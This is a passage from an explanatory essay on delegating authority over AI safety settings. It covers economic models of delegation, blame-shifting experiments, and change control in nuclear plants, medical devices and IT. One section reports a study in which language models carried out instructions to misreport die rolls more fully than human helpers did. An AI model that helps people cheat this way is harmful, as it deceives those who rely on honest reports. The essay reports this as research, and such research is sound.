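Suppose the manager controls two filters, the right setting for each is independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and she has the same bias, b, on both. Her superior requires the two settings to add up to 1. The manager would like both to be looser by the same amount, but the fixed total prevents that. She can only give the looser setting to the filter that needs it more, which is what her superior wants too. The expected loss per filter is 1/24 however large the bias is, half the loss from fixing each setting in advance. Requiring a fixed total does better than two separate caps once b exceeds 1/4.

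The method works only if an error on one filter matters about as much as an error on the other. For example, stricter answers about software flaws do not make up for looser answers about nerve agents.

### Asking for advice instead

The superior could also keep the decision and ask the manager for a recommendation, but both know she has a reason to exaggerate. In the standard model of such advice, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, a manager with a bias of 0.2 can credibly report only whether t is above or below 0.1. Her superior then chooses 0.55 if t is above 0.1 and 0.05 if it is below. At t = 0.1 the manager's ideal setting is 0.3, halfway between those two, so she has no reason to lie about which side t is on. If she tried to report t more precisely, she would have a reason to overstate it.

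The expected loss from advice is about 0.061, compared with 0.040 if the manager decides without a cap and 0.029 if she decides under one. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a principal prefers delegation to advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. He also found cases in which the principal should delegate to an intermediary. At a company, the head of safety might be the intermediary if her preferences lie between those of the review body and the product manager.

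Dessein also concluded that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This is compatible with the case for a veto over agents who always want the same thing, because those agents are an extreme case. For dangerous settings, a veto can be worthwhile even when the manager's bias is modest, because losses rise steeply when a setting is too loose.

Delegation loses some of its advantage if the expert also chooses what to investigate. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* points out that an expert who will make the decision herself gathers only the information she needs to choose the option she prefers. If she has to persuade someone else, she may have reason to gather information that is useful to both of them, and it can then be better to have her advise than decide. A product manager who could change the filter on her own might study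 how many customers it annoys. If she had to convince the head of safety, she would also need to study what it blocks.

Subordinates won't always welcome being consulted. *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) showed that when the parties disagree enough, letting them communicate helps the decision maker and hurts the person with the information.

### Formal and real authority

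So far the superior has been unable to learn t for herself. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, let both people investigate. They define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate look for a good project among several that seem identical at first, some of which would be disastrous. If the superior's investigation succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate's succeeds, she approves whatever he proposes, because his favourite is worth something to her on average, while a blind choice of her own could be a disaster. In that case he makes the decision, although she has formal authority.

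Approving a proposal in this way is rational given what she knows, and it becomes more common when she supervises too many people or has to decide quickly. A company can therefore require a senior signature on every loosening of a safety setting and still leave most decisions to the people who write the requests.

The model assumes that the subordinate's favourite project is never worse for the superior than doing nothing, which may not hold for safety settings. Aghion and Tirole point out that the superior should not rubber-stamp proposals if one of the options would do real harm. If she can check the evidence, she should then refuse approval until the subordinate shows that his proposal is not the harmful option. For the assistant on day 20, the product manager would have to attach the results of tests for dangerous answers at the new threshold, and a request without them would fail automatically.

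Overruling subordinates also does harm, because a subordinate who expects his superior to impose her own choice has less reason to look for a good one. Suppose he finds a workable fix 80% of the time if she never investigates, and his preferred fix is worth 90% as much to the company as the ideal one. The company then gets 72% of the best possible value. Now suppose she investigates, finds the ideal fix a quarter of the time and imposes it. If his effort falls in proportion to his chance of getting his way, he finds a fix 60% of the time. The company gets 25% from her successes and 40.5% from his fixes when she finds nothing, a total of 65.5%, before subtracting the value of her time. Much more investigation would reverse the result, because she would rarely need him.

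This discouragement applies to the search for new ideas. If both sides already know what counts as wrongdoing, as with embezzlement, more checking improves behaviour. So a company can audit whether the product manager stayed under her cap without making her less keen to find a better filter. The model also leaves out any value people place on control for its own sake, which experimenters have measured in the laboratory.

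Subordinates may also withhold information if they fear that a better-informed superior will overrule them. This happens when their interests are far apart, which is also when the superior most needs the information. One remedy is for the superior to build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. Aghion and Tirole also describe contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior reviews the result, reversing it if leaving it in place would be worse for the superior than reversing it. That could suit a change to a system prompt, but not the publication of a model's weights.

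Adding approvers may not help much, because superiors who share the benefit of checking each have a reason to leave the work to the others. In some versions of the model, total checking falls. Requiring two signatures on a risky change works better if each signer has to examine something different.

### Decentralised firms in the Great Recession

Large-scale evidence on delegation comes mostly from ordinary business decisions. In the recession of 1920–21, one manager at the chemical company DuPont wanted to appoint a "dictator" to deal with the crisis, but another, who wanted to give the divisions more freedom, prevailed. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, tested these two views on the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

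They used 2006 interviews with plant managers at medium-sized manufacturers in ten countries, and had sales data for 1,330 firms. The interviewers asked how much a plant manager could invest without permission from headquarters, and who really decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. A separate survey covered about 8,800 American plants. They then compared sales in industries where exports had fallen with sales in industries where they hadn't.

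In the industries where exports fell, sales dropped by about 8.2% a year at decentralised firms and 11.8% at centralised ones. The gap among American plants was nearly the same, at 3.5 percentage points. In the ten-country data, Aghion and colleagues found almost no difference in industries where exports did not fall. Decentralised firms had not grown faster before the recession either, according to NBER's *Decentralization Helps Firms Cope with Downturns*.

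Nobody assigned firms to be centralised or decentralised at random, so some other difference between them could explain the result. Aghion and colleagues ruled out several other explanations, including better management, firm size and the risk of bankruptcy. The pattern also held among plants belonging to the same American firm, so company culture is a less likely explanation. One weakness of the American survey is that it relied on managers in 2010 recalling how their plants had worked in 2005.

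Local knowledge seems to explain at least part of the decentralised plants' advantage. They did better in industries where manufacturers added and dropped products faster, and the advantage came mainly from control over products and sales rather than hiring and investment. This fits the economic models, in which delegation is worth more when the superior is more uncertain. It also gives some support to letting a product manager act on what she hears from blocked users in a fast-changing market. But the study measured sales, productivity and profits. A plant manager who launches a bad product mostly hurts his own firm, while a loosened filter can injure people who never bought anything from the company. A firm could also look successful in these data while taking risks that happened not to materialise.

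Studies disagree on how firms responded to the Great Recession. Aghion and colleagues found that firms facing larger shocks were more likely to decentralise. *Centralization of strategic decisions during the Great Recession*, which covered more than 14,000 manufacturers in seven European countries, found that firms with larger falls in sales tended to centralise. The two studies measured the shock differently. Also, executives at a struggling firm may take back decisions out of fear, whether or not doing so helps the firm.

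## Experiments on delegation and blame

In economic models, a superior delegates because her subordinate knows more than she does. Real superiors may have other motives. A head of safety might hand a decision to a product manager so that angry users and board members will blame the manager if it goes badly, or she might keep it because she likes being in charge. Economists have studied both motives in laboratory games in which participants divide real money and, in some versions, punish each other.

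### Passing on an unfair choice

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into anonymous groups of four, each with a decider, a deputy and two receivers. The decider could split 20 points equally, or give nine each to herself and the deputy and one to each receiver. She could also pass the choice to the deputy, who then had to make it. A randomly chosen receiver could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others. Each point was worth three Swiss francs, about $2.40 at the time.

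The deputy knew nothing the decider didn't know, and the two earned equal amounts under either split. This removed the usual reasons to delegate and left avoiding blame as the main one. The seven versions of the game had 920 participants, including 144 in the main version. Receivers stated in advance how many points they would take away in each possible situation.

When the decider chose the unfair split herself, receivers punished her by taking an average of 4.27 points. When she delegated and the deputy chose it, they took 1.31 points from her and 3.96 from him. Delegating therefore reduced her punishment by 69% and shifted most of the punishment to the deputy. The total taken from the two of them barely changed, at 5.02 points without delegation and 5.27 with it.

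Deciders made use of this. When receivers could not punish anyone, 17% of deciders delegated. When they could, 56% did.

Deciders also earned the most by delegating. Four in ten deputies chose the unfair split, which left the decider with 9 − 1.31 = 7.69 points on average. The others chose the fair split, which left her with 4.76. Her expected payoff was therefore 5.93 points if she delegated, 4.80 if she chose the fair split herself and 4.73 if she chose the unfair one.

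In a version with ten rounds and 96 students, receivers' punishments showed no trend over time, while the share of deciders who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. However, the experimenters reshuffled the groups each round. Colleagues who work together for years may come to recognise an executive who always delegates unpleasant decisions.

In the main version, shifting blame did not noticeably hurt the receivers. About 39% of groups ended with the unfair split when deciders could delegate, and 38% when they could not. There were only 36 groups with delegation and 32 without, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

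### How observers divide the blame

Bartling and Fischbacher proposed that people blame each person according to how much that person's action raised the chance of a bad outcome. Suppose observers think an unfair split is 30% likely before anyone acts and 40% likely once the decider delegates. Her delegation adds 10 percentage points, and a deputy who then chooses the unfair split adds the remaining 60. By this measure, she bears one-seventh of the responsibility and he bears six-sevenths. The measure accounted for 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 37% for the best measure based on outcomes and intentions.

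Two other versions of the game tested the idea. In one, the decider could delegate only to a computerised die, which chose the unfair split 40% of the time. In the other, she could choose the fair split or delegate to the deputy, but could not choose the unfair split herself.

| Who chose the unfair split | Points taken from the decider | Points taken from the deputy |
|---|---|---|
| The decider | 4.27 | 0.75 |
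| The deputy | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The die | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| The deputy, when the decider could not choose it herself | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| The deputy, in the ten-round version | 0.86 | 3.09 |

The measure assigns no blame to chance, so a decider who increases the risk by using a die should bear all the blame. Deciders who used the die did lose many more points than those who delegated to a person. But they lost about a third less than deciders in the same version who chose the unfair split directly, who lost 4.64 points. A company that lets a program adjust its filter thresholds might also be blamed less. However, people may consider an AI system more blameworthy than a die, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

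Oexl ran a similar game with 236 participants in Santa Barbara, but the deputy could not choose a fair split. If the decider delegated, the decider and the deputy got $9 each, and the deputy chose only which receiver got $2 and which got nothing. Everyone knew this. Delegating still reduced the decider's average punishment from $2.58 to $1.92 and increased the deputy's from $0.95 to $1.72.

The responsibility measure can't explain this, because the outcome was certain to be unfair before the deputy did anything. His trivial choice seems to have been enough to attract blame. When he only pressed a button that picked a receiver at random, his punishment did not rise significantly, though this version had fewer participants. By the same logic, an engineer who is told to loosen a filter and chooses only when the change takes effect might share the blame for it.

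Receivers in Santa Barbara still directed slightly more than half of their punishment at the delegator, compared with about a quarter in Zurich. Blame shifts less easily when the delegator has obviously ruled out the decent option.

### Selling the decision

Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, tested an even more passive go-between. One player owned the right to split $10 with a poorer player. The owner could make the split or sell the right to a third player, who had $5 and could not refuse the sale or negotiate the price. A fourth player could then reduce the owner's earnings. Each of the 64 participants played every role once.

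Owners who kept the whole $10 lost an average of $5.22 in punishment. Those who sold the right for $10 lost $4.30 when the buyer kept everything to recover his money. Selling reduced the punishment by 18%, even though in both cases the owner had $10 and the poorer player had nothing. It did not reduce the punishment for milder selfishness, and owners who made $7 lost about $2 whether or not they sold.

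The owner's punishment depended little on what happened to the poorer player after the sale. When the owner sold for $8, punishers took $2.50 from her if the buyer gave the poorer player $2, and $2.56 if he gave nothing. They were apparently judging how much she had taken for herself. An executive who sets an aggressive growth target and leaves the filters to others could receive the same leniency, since the target itself harms nobody.

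The effect varied between people and between games. Only 28 of the 64 participants more often gave the harsher punishment to the direct route than to the indirect one. Participants who had sold the right themselves, or later did so, were more lenient towards other sellers. In a companion game framed around taking money, involving a third person did not reliably reduce punishment.

### Whether the punishment is really blame

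Participants who take money from someone in a game may simply dislike an unequal split, without thinking that anyone did wrong. Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, addressed this objection by asking people directly about blame. His participants read short stories about legislators who delegated decisions to government agencies, and rated how blameworthy each party was. They blamed the legislators significantly less when an agency carried out the decision, even if the agency had no real power to change it. The stories were hypothetical, but the result makes it less likely that the effect comes only from the rules of money-splitting games.

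Having someone else deliver bad news can also backfire. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, the decision maker always chose the split, and either she or a spokesperson announced it. When there was room to shift blame, receivers punished both people more often and more heavily if the spokesperson delivered the bad news. Garofalo and Rott traced this to the way spokespersons worded their messages. A company that sends a junior employee to explain a harmful change may therefore make things worse for both the employee and the executive.

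In the Zurich results, a decider who delegated also lost 1.31 points if the deputy acted unfairly but only 0.24 if he acted fairly, even though she had done the same thing in both cases. If a company examines delegations only after someone gets hurt, it will miss reckless ones that happen to end well, and its managers will learn little from them.

### Getting selfish results through agents

Delegation can also leave the people affected worse off. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. The agents had no direct incentive to favour the principals, yet they acted more in the principals' interest than principals did when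 deciding for themselves.

Agents can be more selfish than their principals without being told to. A principal can keep hiring the agent who gives the least and never say why. She may feel less responsible because she didn't choose the amount, and the agent may feel he is only carrying out her wishes.

Recipients suffered in the hiring experiment but receivers in Zurich did not, possibly because only the hiring experiment let people choose their deputies. Deciders in Zurich had to accept a randomly assigned deputy, and six in ten of those deputies chose the fair split. A company is closer to the hiring experiment. If one safety engineer refuses to loosen a filter, an executive can give the authority to another team in the hope that it will agree. A record of approvals alone would not show this, so the company would also need to record who refused and when the authority moved.

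### Keeping decisions that would be better given away

Some experiments suggest that people delegate too readily, at least when a decision is likely to anger someone, but others suggest that people are too reluctant to delegate.

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's model of authority into a game. Principals often kept the right to decide even when they would have earned more by giving it up. Those in control put more effort into finding a good project than was worthwhile, and many subordinates put in too little. A principal who kept the decision could therefore earn less both because she worked too hard and because her subordinate gave her less help in finding a better option.

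A principal might keep a decision because they dislike risk or distrust the agent, so this doesn't prove that people value control for its own sake. A later experiment separated these motives. Principals first stated the point at which they were indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it. At that point, each option amounted to a lottery with known chances and prizes. The experimenters then asked the same principals to value those lotteries as gambles with no decision attached.

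Suppose a principal is indifferent between deciding and delegating, but values the gamble from deciding at 100 points and the gamble from delegating at 115. The 15-point difference is roughly the value she places on being in control. Most participants placed a positive value on control.

The kind of decision may explain why the two groups of experiments differ. In the blame games, the choice hurt someone who could retaliate, whereas in the authority games nobody outside the relationship suffered, so keeping control was unlikely to anger anyone. A manager who wants both to keep control and to avoid blame would keep the pleasant decisions, such as announcing a new feature, and delegate the ones that may cause trouble, such as how far to loosen a biology filter. Machiavelli advised princes to do much the same, in a line that Bartling and Fischbacher quote at the start of their paper. However,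 none of these experiments gave one person both kinds of decision, so this explanation remains a guess.

People also keep some decisions for themselves in the blame games. In Zurich, 44% of deciders kept the choice although delegating paid best, many of them because they wanted to ensure the fair split. In the Santa Barbara game, delegation always produced an unfair split. Of the 28 deciders there who ended up with an unfair split, 13 chose it themselves and gave up an average saving of 66 cents, which a wish for fairness can't explain. Oexl suggested that handing dirty work to someone else might feel wrong.

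Both motives can leave authority with someone other than the person who would use it best. A company can weaken these motives by allocating authority at the formal review, when nobody knows which later decisions will be embarrassing. An executive then has less opportunity to pick out those decisions and delegate them.

### How far the games resemble a company

The stakes in these games were small. Participants in Zurich earned about 23 francs in the sessions with punishment, including 10 francs for turning up. They were anonymous strangers, and most played only once. A deputy in Zurich could not refuse a decision, but a product manager who could lose her job over one might resist taking it on. Deputies also profited from the unfair split as much as deciders did, which may be one reason receivers were willing to punish them. But an engineer who carries out a threshold change often gains nothing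 from it.

Nobody in the games had a professional duty to the people they hurt. Patients expect a hospital director to protect them, and they may not excuse her because a deputy signed the form. Receivers in the games also saw every relevant move, so they had no audit trail to investigate. After an accident, the public may at first know only which employee made the final change, which would probably make it easier for an executive to shift blame. Investigators can then find the memo in which the executive demanded the change, which would make shifting blame harder. Courts have their own rules for judging someone who delegates and don't have to follow the instincts of the students in these experiments.

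The harm in the games was also certain and immediate. Loosening a filter, by contrast, usually carries a small chance of serious harm, and the person harmed may never learn that anyone changed a setting.

Even so, the basic pattern appeared with different rules, in two countries, and in Hill's direct ratings of blame. This gives companies a reason not to rely on instinct when assigning blame. Suppose the head of safety lets the product manager raise the assistant's threshold to 0.7, and a user gets dangerous help on day 25. Colleagues will probably look first at the manager, who made the last real choice. If the company has already named an accountable owner and recorded who set the limit of 0.7 and why, they will at least have to consider the head of safety's decision too. None of these experiments tested whether such a record changes whom people blame.

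### Instructions that state only an aim

When people delegate to a machine, how they instruct it can affect how honest they are. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025), participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others set up a program to report for them. Depending on the version of the experiment, those who delegated wrote explicit rules for each roll, chose example data for the program to learn from, or set a dial between accuracy and profit.

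| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| Through explicit rules | About 75% |
| Through examples | About 50% |
| Through a broad goal | 12–16% |

A participant who wanted to cheat through explicit rules had to write down a lie, such as an instruction to report a six after rolling a two, whereas one using the dial only had to say that she cared about profit. The programs followed their settings, so the fall in honesty came from the people using them. Honesty fell whether participants had to delegate or chose to.

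In further studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for language models or human helpers. The models were much more likely than the humans to carry out instructions to cheat fully. Prohibitions that named the specific misconduct reduced the models' cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

The results suggest a risk in relying on commander's intent. The intent statement for the assistant set a target of halving wrongful blocks by day 90 and prohibited any increase in dangerous answers. Without that prohibition, it would resemble the profit end of the dial. The head of safety could then get a looser filter without ordering one, and the product manager could say she had only pursued the target.

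The comparison is imperfect, because lying was the only way to earn more from a given die roll, while a product manager can reduce wrongful blocks honestly by improving the filter. But a superior can still test her instruction before sending it by working out the easiest way to meet the target and asking whether she would sign an order to do exactly that. If she wouldn't, the instruction should explicitly forbid that method.

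## Change control in nuclear plants, medical devices and software

A company that allocates authority at the formal review must also decide which later changes can go ahead without another review. Nuclear utilities, medical device makers and IT departments have rules for this, which they call change control. An American nuclear utility applies one general test to any change it proposes. A device maker can ask its regulator to approve particular future changes in advance, and an IT department sorts changes into classes with different approvers.

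### The test for nuclear plants

A nuclear plant in the United States runs under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The utility argues that the plant is safe in a safety analysis report, which describes the equipment, the procedures and the accidents that engineers have analysed. The licence contains technical specifications, which are fixed requirements such as how many emergency pumps must be ready for use. Section 50.59 of the federal licensing rules, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR), allows a utility to change what the report describes without asking the NRC, unless the change would alter the technical specifications or meet any of eight criteria.

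The utility first screens each proposed change to see whether the test applies. It does if the change affects what a piece of equipment is designed to do, how staff perform or control that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. New office lighting would normally not need the test, but a slower valve in a cooling system would. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) reported about 475 screenings and only about five full evaluations per reactor each year.

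In a full evaluation, the utility checks the change against the eight criteria. It must get a licence amendment first if the change would:

1. make an accident that the report analyses more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
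5. create the possibility of a different type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a safety equipment malfunction with a different result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
8. depart from the method of analysis that the report used to show the plant was safe.

The eighth criterion covers calculation methods, even though a new calculation doesn't change the plant, because a utility that could choose any method might find one that made every increase look minimal. A utility may adjust part of an existing method if the results are conservative or essentially the same. It may switch to another method only if the NRC has approved that method for the intended use.

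The utility records why each change it makes without a licence amendment didn't need one. It keeps records of plant changes until the licence ends and records of procedure changes for five years. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of the changes and a summary of each evaluation. The NRC may therefore first learn of a change two years after the utility made it.

An amendment takes more effort because the NRC publishes the request, members of the public can ask for a hearing, and NRC staff write their own safety evaluation. The utility applies the test to its own proposals, knowing that it would be much more convenient to find that no amendment is needed.

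### How small increases add up

The rule does not define "more than minimal", but the industry's guidelines, which the NRC endorsed in 2000, give some numerical thresholds. If a utility calculates how often an accident would happen, it may treat an increase of up to 10% in that frequency as minimal. It may treat an increase in the radiation dose from an accident as minimal if the increase is no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit.

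The utility measures each dose increase from the safety report as it currently stands, including changes since the last formal update. This stops two teams from each assuming that the other has changed nothing, but it also means that each increase raises the starting point for the next. If ten changes in a row each use up a tenth of the remaining gap between the dose and the regulatory limit, about 35% (0.9¹⁰) of the original gap is left. The dose never reaches the limit this way, and the guidelines set a separate ceiling for each kind of accident, but most of the safety margin can still disappear without a formal review.

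An AI company could prevent small changes from adding up to more than its limit by measuring each one from the last formal review instead of from the previous change. A product manager who tried to loosen a filter three times, by 8% each time, would then exceed a 10% limit on her second attempt.

### Breaking the licence in an emergency

Following the licence could make some emergencies worse. Section 50.54(x) therefore lets a utility take reasonable action that departs from a licence condition or technical specification if it must act immediately to protect the public and can see no permitted action that would protect people equally well. Newer licensing rules, also on eCFR, repeat these conditions.

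The lowest-ranking person who may approve the departure is a senior operator, who holds a personal licence from the NRC. If more senior managers are available, they must make the decision instead, and they don't need an operator's licence. Some people in the industry had doubted this, because a template for plants' security plans required even the top official on site to get a senior operator's approval. *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft NRC notice, explained that a utility could require both approvals but didn't have to.

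A manager who arrives halfway through an emergency may outrank the senior operator but understand the reactor less well. A utility can guard against this by requiring both to approve any departure from the technical specifications, though this causes some delay. The utility must report any such departure to the NRC within an hour, whoever approves it. The NRC has less chance to limit these departures in advance than ordinary changes under section 50.59, which the utility has up to 24 months to report.

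### The steam generators at San Onofre

Southern California Edison used section 50.59 when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant, in Unit 2 in 2010 and Unit 3 in 2011. In a steam generator, hot radioactive water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin tubes and boils the clean water around them. The utility sought amendments for some related technical specifications but concluded that the replacement itself didn't need one. This was normal practice. Since 1989, 53 plants had replaced their steam generators under section 50.59, and only six replacements had followed an amendment.

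On 31 January 2012, a tube in Unit 3 began to leak. The utility estimated that the radiation dose to a member of the public was about one two-millionth of the annual limit. But after about a year of use, over 100 tubes had worn down by rubbing against each other. The utility never restarted either reactor and announced in June 2013 that it would close both.

*Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), the NRC's own review, traced the tube wear to a design error. Conditions inside the generators were harsher than the designers had predicted, and the flow made the tubes vibrate. The NRC cited the utility for failing to verify the design and rated the failure at Unit 3 as having low to moderate safety significance.

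The utility had also misapplied the change test when it switched computer programs for part of its analysis. It evaluated the switch as an adjustment to the existing method. NRC inspectors decided that it was a new method, so the utility should have recorded whether the NRC had approved it for that use. They classed the violation as minor because they saw no reasonable likelihood that the switch would have required approval. The Inspector General also found at least 14 other changes of method that the utility's screening had not mentioned.

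In 2009, before the leak, NRC inspectors chose the paperwork for the Unit 2 replacement as one of 35 items to check, and they accepted the utility's conclusion. The NRC Office of the Inspector General later found "no assurance" that they had been right, because nobody knew whether the utility had screened everything it should have. Officials still disagreed after the reactors closed. A former deputy head of the regional office believed the utility should have requested an amendment, and that the NRC would have rejected the design. The acting head of the NRC's reactor office said he couldn't tell whether the utility had needed one.

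Dapas and colleagues concluded that the rule was still adequate, even for large and complex replacements. They argued that Section 50.59 determines who must review a change, and that engineers are supposed to establish that the change is safe before anyone applies it. They are right that better paperwork would not have found the error, because nobody at the utility knew it was there. But if the engineering analysis is wrong, the utility can answer all eight questions carefully and still get the wrong result. This is a weakness because the test's main purpose is to decide when to involve an outside reviewer, who might have caught the error by repeating the calculations.

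Reports give a regulator little control if it doesn't read them on time, and the Inspector General also found that the NRC often reviewed them late. NRC project managers were supposed to review each update of a plant's safety report within 90 days. They met that deadline for only five of 21 recent updates, and took more than a year to review nine. Only two of the 21 reviews mentioned the changes that utilities had made under section 50.59. Two project managers called this work a low priority, and one thought a different group was doing it.

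In July 2026 the agency proposed to relax the test. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let utilities use numerical risk estimates to show that a change would only minimally increase the likelihood of an accident or malfunction. It would also let them change some methods of analysis without prior approval if they had an acceptable programme for checking their models. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC argues that the present rule can require an amendment just because a better tool differs from the old one. The agency would review how a utility establishes that its models are credible, instead of reviewing each model. That could save a lot of effort, but it would rely more on the utility's internal checking, which failed at San Onofre. The NRC's chairman hoped the commissioners would have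 a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### Changes that a medical regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application when a manufacturer makes a significant change to a medical device. This suits a hip implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker describe future changes in its original application and carry them out later without applying again. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022.

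FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out three parts of a plan for an AI-enabled device. First, the maker describes the modifications it intends to make. Second, it explains how it will develop, validate and introduce them, including the data it will use and the results the new version must achieve. Third, it assesses their impact, including benefits and risks.

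For example, the maker of a program that looks for fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. Its protocol could require the new version to find at least 95% of the fractures in 2,000 images kept out of the training data, and to raise no more false alarms than before. If the new version found only 93%, the maker could not release it under the plan. The maker also could not lower the pass mark to 92%, because the FDA had approved the plan with 95%.

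The maker thus commits to a test before it knows the result. At San Onofre, by contrast, the utility chose its methods and judged for itself whether they needed approval. But a plan covers only the changes its maker foresaw, and a manufacturer that wants its device to detect a different disease must go back to the FDA. The nuclear test can also apply to changes nobody foresaw when the plant opened.

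An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for later modifications.

The agency published its general guidance later, first as a draft in April 2023 and then in final form in December 2024. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) describes the final version as largely consistent with the draft. The agency issued the current version in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that this version also covers labelling and quality-system duties, and when a modification still requires a new application. It is too early to know whether devices with predetermined change control plans harm fewer or more patients than devices whose makers apply for each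 change separately. The EU AI Act has its own version of pre-approved changes.

A formal review could approve a similar plan for a chatbot. The company with the over-cautious assistant could have predicted that its filter would block some pharmacists. On day 0, the reviewers might have agreed that the head of safety could raise the threshold to 0.7 for verified pharmacists if the assistant passed a specified test. By day 20, with complaints piling up, she would have had a pass mark that she chose before anyone was pressing her for a result.

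### Standard, normal and emergency changes in software

Many IT departments follow ITIL, guidance on managing IT services, and sort changes into three classes. A standard change is a familiar, low-risk task with a written procedure, such as adding a server from an approved template. Someone approves the procedure once, and staff can then repeat it without asking again. For a normal change, staff assess the risk and get approval before they start. For an emergency change, such as closing a security hole that attackers are already using, they get approval from a smaller group and finish some of the paperwork afterwards.

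In many organisations, a change advisory board reviews normal changes and advises whoever can approve them. The board often meets weekly and includes people from technical teams, security and the affected business units. The 2019 edition of ITIL puts less weight on a central board and encourages organisations to choose an approver to suit each type of change, who may be on the same team as the person making it.

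The system depends on classifying changes correctly. An engineer in a hurry has a reason to classify a change as standard, and a change that was safe for years can become risky when other systems start to depend on it. Updates that a company treats as routine can also cause enormous damage, as in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.

### What the DORA surveys found

The best-known evidence against approval boards comes from DORA, a research programme that surveys software professionals and is now part of Google. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported its early results in *Accelerate* (2018), using more than 23,000 survey responses from 2014 to 2017. Teams that needed outside approval, such as from a manager or a board, released software less often and took longer to release each change and to recover from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams'. Teams that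 relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process at all, performed better.

The 2019 report, with about 1,000 respondents, found much the same. Respondents whose organisations required formal outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers, and the report found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. People who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be among the top performers. Some of the harm attributed to formal approval may therefore come from confusion about the process.

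These results are a good reason to doubt that a weekly meeting catches ordinary bugs. A board member who spends five minutes on a change she didn't write is unlikely to find an error that its author and the automated tests missed. But part of the correlation comes from how DORA measured performance. Two of its four measures were how often a team releases software and how quickly a change reaches users, and waiting for approval makes both worse almost by definition.

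Poor performance may also lead organisations to adopt approval boards. A bank that set up a board in response to several bad outages would appear in the survey as a poor performer with a board. Organisations with old, fragile systems may both need more approval and have more trouble releasing software. The same person usually reported both the approval process and the results, so someone frustrated with her employer might give gloomy answers to both sets of questions.

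This evidence reveals little about rare disasters. Suppose 1,000 teams each make 500 changes a year, and half of the teams have outside approval. Without approval, one change in 100,000 causes a disaster, and approval halves that risk. The teams without approval would together average 2.5 disasters a year, and the others 1.25. But in about one year out of three, the teams with approval would by chance have at least as many disasters as the rest. The surveys also counted failed changes regardless of severity, so a ten-minute outage and a leak of everyone's medical records would each count once.

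A company can therefore use the DORA results to justify dropping outside approval for most changes to an assistant, such as a new layout or a faster search tool. To drop it for changes to a biology filter, the company needs evidence about the failures that approval is supposed to prevent.

DORA has more recently studied AI coding tools. In its 2024 survey, greater use of AI was associated with slightly slower delivery and less stable software. In its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, it was associated with faster delivery but still with less stable software. These are again correlations, but they suggest that change control will have to handle more changes and that teams can't assume their tests are still adequate.

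### Government cloud services

FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, used to require providers to ask the government agency using their service for permission before making a significant change. In 2025 it published rules that replace most of these requests with notices.

Providers can do routine, recurring work, such as installing security patches, without a special notice. An adaptive change improves or adjusts the service without fundamentally altering it, and providers report it within ten business days of finishing it. For a transformative change, such as a major new capability that alters the service's risks, they send initial plans at least 30 business days in advance, final plans at least ten business days before the change, and further notices afterwards. A change that would put the service in a different security category needs a new assessment.

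A provider can therefore fix a weakness without waiting in a queue, and its customers still get several weeks to object to the largest changes or prepare for them. But the provider decides how to classify each change, as a nuclear utility does when it screens changes. Notices also help only if people read them, and the NRC's experience with its 90-day reviews is not encouraging.

### The systems side by side

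| System | Who decides | Test | Record | When the regulator or customer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear change under 50.59 | The utility | Eight criteria, applied to the current safety report | Written evaluation | Within 24 months |
| Nuclear emergency departure | At least a senior operator, or a more senior manager if available | Immediate need to protect the public, with no adequate permitted action apparent | Report of the departure | Within an hour |
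| Medical change control plan | The maker, under a plan the FDA has approved | Pass marks in the plan | Test results in the maker's quality records | Sees the plan before the device goes on sale |
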